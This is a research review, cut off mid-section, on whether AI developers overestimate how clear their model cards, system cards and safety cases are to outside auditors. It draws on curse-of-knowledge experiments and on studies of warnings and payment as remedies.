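# Do AI developers overestimate how clear their safety documentation is to outside auditors, and do warnings or incentives correct it?

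## The documents, their readers and the curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of a better-informed person to overestimate what a less-informed person knows or will conclude. AI developers risk making this mistake when they write model cards, system cards and safety cases, which describe a system's safety to people who did not build it. Outside auditors (people or organizations that assess a developer's safety claims without working for the developer) depend heavily on these documents. A developer who overestimates how much an auditor will understand may unintentionally leave out something the auditor needs.

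Experiments in other settings have documented the curse of knowledge well. It plausibly leads AI developers to overestimate how clear their safety documentation is to auditors, but no published experiment has asked developers to predict what auditors will take from a document and then tested the auditors. Warning people about the bias does little to correct it. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to pay people for accuracy or make them justify their judgements, so the common claim that nothing works is too strong.

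### Model cards, system cards and safety cases

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record to be published with a machine-learning model by whoever releases it. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors across which performance may vary (such as demographic groups or environmental conditions), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper's two sample cards cover a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, both far narrower than today's general-purpose models.

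Mitchell and colleagues did not want the model details section of a model card to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also accepted that a developer might be unable to describe the training data in full, and asked in that case for a bare minimum, such as how the data are spread across demographic groups or other relevant factors. A model card can therefore omit some information and still follow the format. Its intended readers ranged from machine-learning practitioners and software developers to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. One or two pages had to serve them all, so even a careful writer would find it hard to judge whether the reader will understand.

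A system card covers the whole product around a model. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes it as an account of how an entire AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual contents into four groups: an overview with intended uses, details of the model and its data, evaluation results, and limitations with known biases. But there is no standard format, and developers use the label for different things. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their most capable models, and fill them with safety tests and accounts of how the model behaves under attack. Microsoft puts similar material in "transparency notes", and Google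 mostly in model cards. The kind of system card that matters to an auditor is the one OpenAI and Anthropic publish, a long document released with a model or product that reports safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for release.

A safety case, by the standard definition, is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) start from this definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. British regulators and engineers first used safety cases formally in the nuclear industry in 1965, and their use later spread to fields such as healthcare, car automation and high-rise buildings. A typical safety case has claims at the top ("this model cannot give meaningful help with a cyberattack"), evidence at the bottom, and arguments in between that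 explain why the evidence supports the claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence used in AI safety cases: behavioural tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), benchmark comparisons, structured expert judgement, logs from real use, and explanations of a model's internal workings.

A safety case must by definition be comprehensible, so one that its readers cannot follow has failed even if every claim in it is true. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for AI cyber risk in which a claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A specialist may not notice the missing argument because they supply it automatically. It is unclear whether that happened with this template, but the curse of knowledge would produce this kind of omission. Feakins and colleagues also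 complain more broadly that developers tend to write AI safety cases late, to justify a release, whereas older industries maintain them from the start of design until the system is retired.

Some recent documents fall between these types. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for instance, argue for a conclusion about the level of risk, as a safety case does, but without the formal notation.

### Who reads them

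Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the developer and see material that the public does not. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. One aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors for its own pilot. Such work can be narrow in scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, spent on the company's internal alignment evaluations (tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation).

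Access varies a lot even for one evaluator and one document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the same report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

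Regulators and other government bodies are usually further removed from the work. They may receive information that the public never sees, and NTIA gives the example of confidential reports to government about large training runs. They can also ask follow-up questions, and one organisation that commented to NTIA described model cards as a starting point for a regulator's investigation. But regulators often lack daily contact with the people who ran the tests, so they have to rely more on the documents.

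Everyone else, including academics, journalists, civil-society researchers and staff at rival companies, has only the public text. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes of a "massive information asymmetry" between AI companies and outside scientists, and considers the companies' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She also reports that researchers at AI companies study each other's system cards and risk reports and generally find too little practical detail in them. These readers are about as expert as the writers, so the problem is missing detail rather than a lack of background knowledge. The companies could have left the detail out to keep it secret just as easily as because they misjudged what readers needed.

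In a May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the evidence in the report. Further evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. Still, METR mainly objected to the quality of the reasoning and of a staff survey, which is a different problem from unclear writing.

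Evaluators face the same problem when they write for the public. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, believes that a careful reader of one METR incident report can interpret it about as well as she can. She may be right, since METR made an effort to publish its evidence. But she is a well-informed writer estimating what less-informed readers will understand, and the curse of knowledge distorts such estimates.

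### The curse of knowledge as a number

The term comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989), which credits the psychologist Robin Hogarth with suggesting it. Economists had generally assumed that a better-informed party to a deal can work out what the other side thinks. Camerer and colleagues argued that people can't do this reliably because they can't set aside what they know.

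Their example is an investor's report on Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings rose by about 30 cents in 1980. The remark stands out as a clue only to someone who already knows this, but that person may feel that any attentive reader would have predicted the rise. In the same way, a developer rereading a system card can find a point about the test setup obvious even though the card mentions it only in passing.

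The formal version starts with two sets of information. Call the smaller one $I_0$ (what the auditor has) and the larger one $I_1$ (what the developer has, which includes everything in $I_0$). Let $X$ be the quantity that both are trying to estimate. The auditor's best estimate is $E(X \mid I_0)$. If the developer has to predict that estimate, the correct prediction is the estimate itself, and the developer's extra knowledge should make no difference:

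$$E[E(X \mid I_0) \mid I_1] = E(X \mid I_0)$$

Probability theorists call this the law of iterated expectations. A person under the curse of knowledge breaks it, and predicts something between the auditor's estimate and their own. Camerer and colleagues model the prediction as a weighted average:

$$\text{prediction} = w \times (\text{informed judgement}) + (1 - w) \times (\text{uninformed judgement})$$

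Solving for $w$ gives an index of the bias:

$$w = \frac{\text{prediction} - \text{uninformed judgement}}{\text{informed judgement} - \text{uninformed judgement}}$$

At $w = 0$ the informed person predicts the uninformed one correctly, and at $w = 1$ treats everybody else as fully informed. Values outside that range are possible but rare.

Here is an invented example. A developer has tested whether a model will help with a dangerous task, and ran the test with safeguards off, meaning without the filters and monitors that protect the public version. An auditor needs to know this. With safeguards off, the result shows roughly what the model is able to do; with safeguards on, a reassuring result might only mean that a filter worked. The system card never states the setting outright, though a few details hint at it. The developer expects 80% of auditors to infer it. In fact 30% do. Had the card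 told them all, 100% would know. Then

$$w = \frac{80 - 30}{100 - 30} = \frac{50}{70} \approx 0.71$$

The developer's prediction has gone about 71% of the way from what auditors really conclude to what they would conclude with full information.

The raw gap of 50 percentage points is the overestimation of clarity, which is the share of readers the writer expects to understand a passage minus the share who do. This gap can shrink while the index $w$ stays the same. In another invented example, if 90% of auditors had understood and the developer had predicted 95%, the index would still be 0.5, but the overestimate would be only 5 points and few auditors would have misunderstood. For someone deciding whether a document needs rewriting, the raw gap and the share of readers who missed the point matter more than $w$ does. The index also becomes unstable when informed and uninformed judgements are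 nearly equal, because its denominator approaches zero.

The uninformed judgement depends on who the auditor is. An evaluator with employee-like access may already know about the safeguards from talking to staff, and a regulator might ask about them, but an outsider has only the card's hints. The same card can therefore be clear enough for the evaluator and badly unclear for the outsider. A developer who hears mostly from embedded evaluators could easily overestimate how clear the card is to other readers.

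### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who apply the curse of knowledge to AI documentation tend to treat three claims as one: that writers overestimate how clear their documents are, that this overestimate makes them leave things out, and that warnings or incentives reduce the overestimate. Each claim could be true even if the next one is false.

To show that writers overestimate their clarity, a study must compare what the writer of a passage predicts readers will conclude with what they do conclude. Readers' complaints provide at most the second of these. In the interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant called the standard model card "fantastic" for an engineer but doubted that it met a client's needs, and another found it closer to the summary of an academic paper than to a general explanation. These comments make overestimation plausible but don't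 establish it, because the writers may have known that non-engineers would struggle. Another participant blamed uninformative cards on the difficulty of making them.

Researchers should also include a comparison group, because a developer with no inside knowledge might still predict 80% by overrating auditors' skill. They can put the same question to people who have read the card but know nothing more. If those people predict about 30% and the developers predict 80%, the developers' extra knowledge probably explains the difference. Camerer and colleagues ran a check of this kind and found that uninformed people predicted other uninformed people's estimates without systematic error.

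Overestimating clarity could plausibly lead to under-disclosure (leaving out information that an auditor needs to judge a safety claim, whether or not on purpose). Camerer and colleagues remark in their conclusion that the curse of knowledge makes expertise seem more widely shared than it is, and so reduces the apparent need to pass it on, but their experiments did not test this inference. The curse could also increase disclosure. They note that the seller of a defective product may lower the price because the defect seems obvious, although the buyer cannot see it. Similarly, a developer who is convinced that auditors will spot an awkward fact anyway has little to lose by stating it.

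An auditor also can't tell from a document why something was left out. NTIA complains that differences between published documents make it hard to tell obfuscation from things the developer does not know. Sometimes the reason is on record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That omission was deliberate, so it isn't a case of overestimating the reader. An experiment would give good evidence for the curse of knowledge if it corrected some writers' estimates of how clear they were, say by showing them how auditors misread a draft, and those writers then added the missing facts more often than writers who saw no such results. The best facts to use would be ones that developers lose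 nothing by disclosing, because secrecy would then be an unlikely reason for omitting them.

Testing the remedies means randomly assigning writers to receive a warning, payment for accurate predictions, or neither, and comparing their errors. In the 1989 experiments, people showed the bias even when they were paid for accurate predictions, but measuring the effect of payment requires comparing them with an unpaid group. The choice of outcome also matters, because a warned developer might cut the prediction from 80% to 50% and publish the same card. The index would fall from 0.71 to about 0.29, but 70% of auditors would still not know that the safeguards were off.

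## Experiments on how well people predict what others will understand

Psychologists have often compared what people predict an audience will understand with what it actually understands, using simple messages such as tapped songs, spoken sentences and emails. Most of the participants were students with nothing at stake, and the messages were all much shorter and easier to understand than a system card.

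### Songs, sentences and emails

The most famous and most extreme result comes from Newton's (1990) Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. Newton gave some participants a list of 25 well-known songs and had them tap the rhythm of one for a listener. According to the commonly cited figures, which Collins gives in *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge*, tappers predicted that listeners would identify half the songs, but listeners identified 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. Newton never published the experiment as an article, so most people who cite it rely on later summaries.

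In the tapping experiment, the tapper can hear the tune in their head, but the listener hears only a series of knocks. The experiment illustrates the problem vividly but is a poor guide to its size, because tapping removes the melody and the words, and hardly any ordinary message loses that much information.

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) used ordinary sentences to test whether speakers can tell when they have been understood. They seated 40 pairs of people, mostly undergraduates, face to face. One person read out sentences with two possible meanings, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and tried to convey the meaning the researchers had assigned. The speaker then turned away, so as not to see the listener's face, and judged whether the listener had understood. Twelve of the sentences had ambiguous grammar, like the one about Angela,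 and four had an ambiguous word, such as "letter". According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, speakers thought they had conveyed their meaning 72% of the time. Listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, so speakers succeeded 61% of the time and overestimated their success by 11 percentage points.

Another figure from this experiment seems to have been garbled on its way to the public. The Maroon and an article from the university's news office, Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both report that when speakers thought a listener had understood, they were wrong 46% of the time. This doesn't fit the other numbers. Speakers thought they had succeeded with 72 sentences in every 100, and 46% of 72 is 33. That would leave 22 sentences that listeners understood although the speaker thought they hadn't, whereas Schonwlad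 puts such underestimates at only 12%. Everything adds up if the 46% is a share of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, and the 12% a share of those they understood:

| Per 100 sentences | Listener understood | Listener misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker thought the listener understood | 54 | 18 |
| Speaker thought the listener did not | 7 | 21 |

On this reading, speakers who felt understood were wrong about a quarter of the time (18 in 72), and speakers failed to notice nearly half of all misunderstandings. Listeners were no better at noticing them, since they were equally confident whether or not they had understood. An auditor who confidently misreads a system card therefore has no reason to ask the developer about it.

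Keysar and Henly also told 37 other people what each speaker meant, played them the recordings, and asked which meaning the listener had taken away. These overhearers thought the speakers had been understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true rate. They knew the intended meaning just as the speakers did, so if that knowledge were enough to produce the bias, as is usually assumed, they should have overestimated too.

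Keysar's explanation is that speaking takes mental effort, which leaves less capacity for judging the listener, and that speakers know which pauses and stresses they used to make the meaning clear. This second factor is still inside knowledge, though more about how the speaker tried to communicate the fact than about the fact itself. If something similar holds for documents, a colleague who knows the test results but didn't write the passage might judge its clarity better than the writer. This is a guess from one experiment with spoken sentences, but it would be easy to test.

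The bias index $w$ puts the studies on one scale if we take 100% as the score of a fully informed audience. It is about 0.49 for Newton's tappers, about 0.28 for Keysar and Henly's speakers, and slightly below zero for the overhearers. The index depends heavily on the task, and it would be a mistake to apply any of these values to AI developers.

Email is closer to documentation because the reader has only the text. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey emotion and tone, such as sarcasm, by email. People tended to overestimate how well they could do it. One experiment helps explain why. As the British Psychological Society describes it, participants emailed a joke and estimated how funny the recipient would find it. Those who had first watched a video of the joke being performed overestimated by more, even though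 the recipient would never see the video. A developer who watches a model behave alarmingly during a test and then describes the episode in two sentences is much like a sender who has seen the video. But finding a joke funny is different from understanding it, and a safety evaluator is trying to convey facts more than tone.

Whether the writer has an audience present might also matter. In *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness*, Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010) had people read ambiguous sentences either to a listener or alone. Speakers overestimated how well they would get the meaning across only when a listener was present, which Fay and colleagues took as evidence that the bias comes from the social situation. This result alone suggests that people writing for absent auditors should mostly avoid the bias, but the email experiments found it even though the recipient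 was absent. Perhaps writing an email feels more like talking to someone than writing a 200-page system card does. None of these experiments settles whether the bias affects people writing long documents.

System cards also contain many charts, and what people know affects what they see in a chart. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication*, Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri (2020) told each participant one of several stories about political events, then showed them a graph of polling data. Each story made a different pattern stand out. Participants then predicted what viewers who had heard no story would notice. They tended to choose the pattern their own story had made obvious, although the researchers had told them to ignore the story. What uninformed viewers notice doesn't depend on which story a participant heard, so predictions that change with the story can't all be right.

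In 1995 Keysar and Bly found that knowing what an idiom means biases people's estimates of whether others will understand it. The essay *Illusion of Transparency* gives an example from their study, "come the uncle over someone", which hardly anyone today could interpret. Technical terms in AI evaluation seem likely to have the same effect on people who use them every day, though the study didn't test such terms.

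### Who the audience is

Later experiments give little evidence that people are better at predicting what others will understand when they know their audience well, or when they know it lacks crucial background.

In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) asked participants to use ambiguous phrases to convey meanings to a friend or spouse, or to strangers. Participants overestimated their success more with the friend or spouse. In another experiment, participants followed someone's directions for picking up objects, some of which only the participant could see. They were more likely to look at and reach for one of these hidden objects when a friend gave the directions than when a stranger did. Savitsky and colleagues suggest that people keep track of a stranger's point of view because they know they have to, but make less effort to do so with friends.

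Evaluators who work inside an AI company for weeks might become more like friends in this sense, and the developer's confidence could then rise faster than the evaluators' understanding. Savitsky and colleagues studied personal relationships, so it is unclear how far their finding extends to working ones.

*The extreme illusion of understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) reports that native Mandarin speakers who said things in Chinese to Americans overestimated how well the Americans understood, even after learning that the Americans knew no Chinese. Of the experiments in this section, this one gives the least reason to hope that developers will compensate once they know that a regulator has no background in machine learning.

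The listeners also thought they understood more than they did, and the latest experiments in this line of work focus on them. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) played 12 recorded sentences to 116 native Italian speakers who knew neither Spanish nor Chinese. Some heard Spanish and others a Chinese dialect. Each sentence had four possible intentions. "What time is it?", for example, could be a real question, a hint that the speaker wanted to leave, a flirtation or an expression of surprise at how late it was. The Italians saw a translation of the words, picked one of the four intentions and said whether they thought they were right.

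The first group of listeners were right 40% of the time with Spanish, compared with 25% for guessing, and did no better than guessing with the Chinese dialect. But they overestimated their understanding more with Spanish. Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with 296 Mandarin speakers, for whom the Chinese dialect was the familiar-sounding language, and the pattern reversed as predicted. Both groups felt more confident with the language closer to their own, and this appeared to account for the larger overestimate.

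Like the Italians, an auditor with some technical background may recognise most of the words in a system card and therefore feel that they have grasped the developer's claims. A complete outsider would understand less but might ask for clarification sooner. The experiment measures how well readers think they understand, so it isn't direct evidence about writers, but it suggests one reason why writers could go uncorrected for a long time.

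Ren and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and the journal's team reproduced the calculations, which makes their work better evidence than most of the older studies. But it isn't independent of earlier research, because Keysar contributed to all three of these projects and the 2002 experiment, and the 2026 study adapted its sentences from Savitsky and colleagues. The pattern has appeared in several languages and audiences, but much of the work comes from one group of collaborators using similar materials.

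### How large the effect is

One study with large samples found a much smaller effect for a version of the curse of knowledge than the original study had. In the original, from 2007, the psychologists Birch and Bloom showed adults a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all of them, so that a red container now stands where the blue one was. Participants then gave the probability that Vicki would look in each container first. Vicki should look in the blue one, because she thinks the violin is there.

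Birch and Bloom asked participants where Vicki would look for a violin that Denise had moved without her knowledge. Participants who were told that the violin was now in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there at 34% on average, compared with 23% among those told only that Denise had moved it. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowing the truth had influenced people's judgement of what Vicki believed. A third group, told that the violin was in a purple container in a spot where Vicki had no reason to look, showed no such effect. Birch and Bloom inferred that people's own knowledge misleads them mainly when they can think of a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it.

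Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the task in seven experiments with about 3,000 people in total, compared with 150 in the original study. They measured the effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The original results imply $d = 0.47$ for the effect of knowing where the violin is, while the seven new experiments together gave $d = 0.20$. The effect of plausibility fell further, from 0.65 to 0.24.

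A study of the original size would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20. When a study that small does detect an effect, the estimate is often too large, because only an unusually large difference would have stood out from the noise. Keysar and Henly had only 40 speakers, so their 11-point difference may also be too large, although each speaker judged 16 sentences, which gives steadier results than one answer per person.

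Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubted that the violin task measures the curse of knowledge at all. In two of the seven experiments, people gave the red container higher ratings when they knew the violin was in the purple one than when they didn't know where it was, although knowing this shouldn't push anyone towards the red container. In another experiment, the pattern was reversed. They suggested that people may have been struggling to keep two versions of the story in mind, or that mentioning a rival point of view made them pay closer attention to Vicki's.

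The task also differs from predicting whether a message will be understood. Vicki is fictional, so researchers can compare predictions only between groups, not with real behaviour. Participants don't judge the clarity of anything they wrote themselves. They can also deduce the right answer, the blue container, by keeping track of what Vicki saw. A developer has to estimate how many auditors will notice a hint on page 94, which leaves far more room for the developer's own impression of the text to affect the answer.

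The small effect in the violin task therefore doesn't show that writers' overestimates are small. It is evidence against the view that adults can hardly ever set aside what they know, and a good reason to distrust the exact numbers from any small study in this field, including those that support the bias. Seven equally large experiments on predicting how readers interpret a technical document would be much more useful here than seven more on the violin task.

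### Why knowledge might distort the prediction

Psychologists disagree about why people mispredict what others will understand, and their competing explanations imply different mistakes and different remedies. Suppose a developer ran a test with safeguards off and predicts that 80% of auditors will infer this from a card, when only 30% do.

One explanation is that people start from their own view and adjust too little. The card is clear to the developer, so their estimate of how likely an outsider is to understand it starts near 100%. They lower it for each reason they can think of that an outsider might miss the point, and stop once the number feels reasonable. Epley, Keysar and others defended this idea in two 2004 papers, which Keysar's Multilingualism and Decision-Making Lab in Chicago lists among its work. In one, they compared children with adults and argued that both start from an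 equally self-centred view but adults correct it more. If this is right, a developer in a hurry should overestimate more than one with an afternoon to think, and the errors should nearly always be too optimistic.

A closely related idea is that people fail to suppress what they know. On this account, developers misjudge the card more because they can't read it as if they didn't know the fact than because they stop early. Each time a developer reaches a vague phrase about "the research configuration", they think "safeguards off" and fill the gap themselves. Extra time might then help little, because the fact keeps coming to mind. Someone who never learned about the setting, or has forgotten it, should judge the passage better.

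Or the developer may mistake ease of processing for common knowledge. By the twentieth reading, a paragraph is easy to follow, and the developer attributes this to the writing. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that people could overestimate what others understand even without knowing the relevant fact themselves. A manager who had sat through every draft without learning how the test worked might find the passage clear because it was familiar. A 2017 paper by Birch and colleagues, *A curse of knowledge in the absence of knowledge?*, argues that people do misread familiarity in this way when they judge what their peers know.

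Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, prefer a fourth explanation, that people who have learned something lack good cues about those who haven't. Before a person learns a fact, their own struggle with it is a decent guide to how hard others will find it. Afterwards they no longer have that cue or an equally informative one. On this account, a developer might know that they are a bad stand-in for an auditor and still have no idea which passages auditors will find unclear.

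In Tullis and Feder's first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. They went through the set three times. Tullis and Feder compared the estimates with the results of a separate group of 100 students, who had already answered the questions with no help and got 44% right on average.

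| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers correct | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average overestimate of others (percentage points) | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation between estimates and real difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The last row shows how well people could tell the hard items from the easy ones, a skill that the other experiments in this section mostly ignore. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates tracked the real difficulty perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track it at all. Developers need this skill at least as much as an accurate average, because a system card can't spell out everything and the writer has to choose which ten items to explain in full. A developer who lowered every estimate by 12 points would get the average right but still choose the same ten items.

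The second experiment added a proper comparison by showing students the correct answers to only a random half of the questions. On questions whose answers they never saw, their average estimates stayed almost exactly right. In Tullis and Feder's fitted model, the overestimate on those questions was under one point throughout, while on questions whose answers students had seen, it rose from about 6 points to about 10. This is good evidence that knowing the answers caused the overestimate, rather than general optimism about each other. It also suggests that much of the overestimate appears with the first exposure and that later rounds add to it.

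But seeing the answer made students better at ranking the questions by difficulty, raising the correlation by about 0.1. An answer contains clues about difficulty, such as whether the name is a familiar one. A complete outsider may therefore judge the average clarity of documentation well but be less good at picking out the difficult parts. Repetition worsened the ranking whether or not students saw the answers, so learning the facts doesn't explain all of that decline.

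In the third experiment, students didn't have to answer a question before making each estimate, and half the questions were shown with their answers. They still overestimated by roughly 6 points more on those questions, but neither the average nor the ranking got worse over the three rounds. Tullis and Feder think that having to answer draws people's attention to their own ability. They also warn against reading too much into a comparison between separate experiments, and the fourth experiment tested the idea directly.

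To separate the mechanisms, the paper compared how well a student's own experience with a question (whether they got it right, and how quickly) predicted how many untrained people would know the answer with how heavily the student's estimates relied on that experience. If people fail to suppress their own knowledge, their reliance on it should increasingly exceed its usefulness as they learn. In the first experiment, the excess shrank instead. The fitted weights were about 0.57 for reliance and 0.48 for usefulness in the first round, and about 0.30 and 0.29 in the third. Students seem to have noticed that their own success was no longer a good guide to what others knew, and relied on it less. Their estimates still became noisier, because they had nothing better to use.

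The fourth experiment, with 352 students, tried to reduce their reliance on their own experience. Students first studied some of the answers up to three times and others not at all. One group then answered each question just before estimating what others would know, while the other made all its estimates before answering any. The group that estimated first relied less on its own experience (a weight of 0.48 against 0.55) but ranked the questions no more accurately (0.47 against 0.48). Tullis and Feder conclude that relying too heavily on one's own experience isn't the main problem.

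This last step is weaker than it looks. The real usefulness of people's own experience was only about 0.35 in both groups, so even the group that relied on it less still relied on it far too much. The experiment shows that a small reduction in reliance doesn't help with ranking, but a large one might. The average overestimate also grew strongly with study in both groups, though somewhat less among those who estimated first, roughly as expected if attention to one's own knowledge contributes to the overestimate.

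Tullis and Feder say that their data separate the explanations only for ranking, and don't show which one accounts for the average overestimate. Insufficient adjustment, poor suppression and misread fluency could therefore each explain why the invented developer says 80% when the truth is 30%. The lack of cues seems to be the best available explanation of why the same developer would also pick the wrong passages to clarify. More than one of these explanations could easily apply to the same person. If the lack of cues matters as much as Tullis and Feder think, telling developers that they are biased should help less than giving them information about how auditors read.

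The laboratory may also make it too easy for people to discount what they know. The students had learned the answers minutes earlier, in the same room, so they could infer that anyone who had missed the session wouldn't know them. Tullis and Feder expect more bias after a delay, once people have forgotten where their knowledge came from. A developer who has spent a year on a model will often have forgotten whether a fact about its testing came from a published paper or a meeting.

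## Experiments on warnings, payment and accountability

Paying people to think harder should help if they stop adjusting their estimates too soon, but much less if they can't suppress their own knowledge or if they lack good cues about what others know. Researchers often write, as if it were settled, that the curse of knowledge persists despite warnings, payment and accountability.

The experiments behind this claim are more mixed. Two of the main payment experiments paid every informed participant, so they can't show what difference the money made. Much of the research on warnings is about hindsight bias, in which people who have learned an answer overestimate how much they knew beforehand. A remedy that fails to correct hindsight bias might still help someone predict what another reader will understand.

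### Experiments that paid everyone

The claim about payment rests largely on a 1989 experiment by Camerer and colleagues. They first gave 51 Wharton business students reports on eight companies, taken from Value Line, a research service for investors. Each report covered a company's earnings up to 1979 and its prospects, and the students forecast its earnings per share for 1980. Students earned $1 for each forecast within 10% of the true figure. None of the companies was well known, and no student seemed to remember anything about them from outside the reports.

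Other students then received the same reports with the true 1980 earnings added, and estimated the first group's average forecast. At the University of Chicago, 32 MBA students did this on their own, again earning $1 for each estimate within 10% of the correct answer. Thirteen of them also learned the actual average forecast after each estimate. With or without this feedback, the students' estimates leaned towards the true earnings. The true earnings were above the average forecast for some companies and below it for others, so general optimism can't explain the result. The feedback had no consistent effect, though with groups of 13 and 19, only a large effect would have been easy to detect.

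Camerer and colleagues also tested whether a market would correct the bias, as many economists would expect. Two groups of nine Wharton students, who also knew the true earnings, traded an asset for each company. The asset paid a dividend equal to the first group's average forecast, so a trader who wrongly believed that the first group had foreseen a rise in earnings would pay too much for it. Traders could also sell assets they didn't own, which let anyone who noticed an inflated price profit from it. Each company's asset was traded for two four-minute periods. Traders wrote down their estimates of the average forecast before, between and after these periods, and earned 25 cents for each estimate within 10% of it.

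Prices settled between the average forecast and the true earnings, and were usually closer to the forecast in the second period than in the first. By the end, the traders' own estimates showed about half as much bias as those of the Chicago students who had worked alone. Camerer and colleagues think this happened because the less biased traders bid and traded slightly more often than the others, which let everyone else learn from the prices. The traders also had a fair idea of how accurate their estimates had been compared with the others'. When they predicted their own ranks afterwards, the predicted and actual ranks correlated at 0.58 in one market and 0.78 in the other.

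Trading may not fully explain the halving, because the traders also came from a different university than the Chicago students and had taken part in market experiments before. The reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. If trading does reduce the bias, an AI company might get some of the benefit by having several team members separately estimate how auditors will read a system card and then compare their numbers. This would help only if the less biased members influenced the others, as less biased traders seem to have influenced the market.

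Camerer and colleagues conclude that incentives don't reduce the bias, but their experiment shows only that the bias survives a small payment, because every informed student had an incentive. If unpaid students would have had a bias index of 0.8 and payment brought it down to 0.5, payment would have removed more than a third of the bias, and the published results would look the same. The payment rule was also crude, since a student who cut an error from 30% to 15% earned nothing extra.

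The same gap appears in a later set of experiments with larger payments. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, showed 66 students video clips that alternated between two almost identical pictures. In one clip, the shadow of a helicopter vanished from below a jeep. Most people can't find such a difference, but it is obvious once pointed out. The students predicted what percentage of their uninformed classmates would spot the difference. They earned $10 if they were within 2 percentage points and $5 if they were within 5.

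Only 20% of uninformed students found the difference. Students who didn't know the answer predicted on average that 30% would find it, while those who knew the answer predicted 58%. Even students without the answer were somewhat too optimistic, and knowing it raised the average prediction by another 28 points. Again, everyone could earn money for accuracy, so it is unclear whether unpaid students would have predicted a higher figure.

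Thirteen of the uninformed students spotted the difference by themselves, and on average they predicted that 63% of their classmates would too. Finding the answer unaided did not seem to teach them how hard it was to find, though the group was small and some of them may have found it quickly. A developer who had to search test logs for a fact may likewise forget that auditors can't do the same.

These experiments are more useful for showing how people try to earn the money. In one part, students could pay 50 cents to open an envelope containing the answer before making their prediction. Nineteen of the 66 did, and none of them won anything, while those who left the envelope closed earned $1.49 on average. In another experiment, 53 students had to tie their pay to someone predicting how long other people would take to solve a puzzle, and could choose a predictor who knew the solution or one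 who didn't. Thirty-three chose one who knew, although those predictors earned less on average ($1.46 compared with $1.77, a difference of borderline statistical significance).

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to try harder, but some will try the wrong thing. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example that companies may ask the person who knows most about a product to write its manual, although someone who knows less might do it better. An AI company that wanted auditors to understand a system card could easily make the same choice and have the people who ran the tests write the card and judge whether it is clear.

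### Payment compared with no payment

The best evidence that payment can help comes from a taste test in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004). The researchers stopped 61 students outside a university dining hall and gave each a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi, telling them which was which. The students then estimated what percentage of people who hadn't been told would identify the drinks correctly. Before estimating, a random half learned that the most accurate estimate would win a $50 gift certificate.

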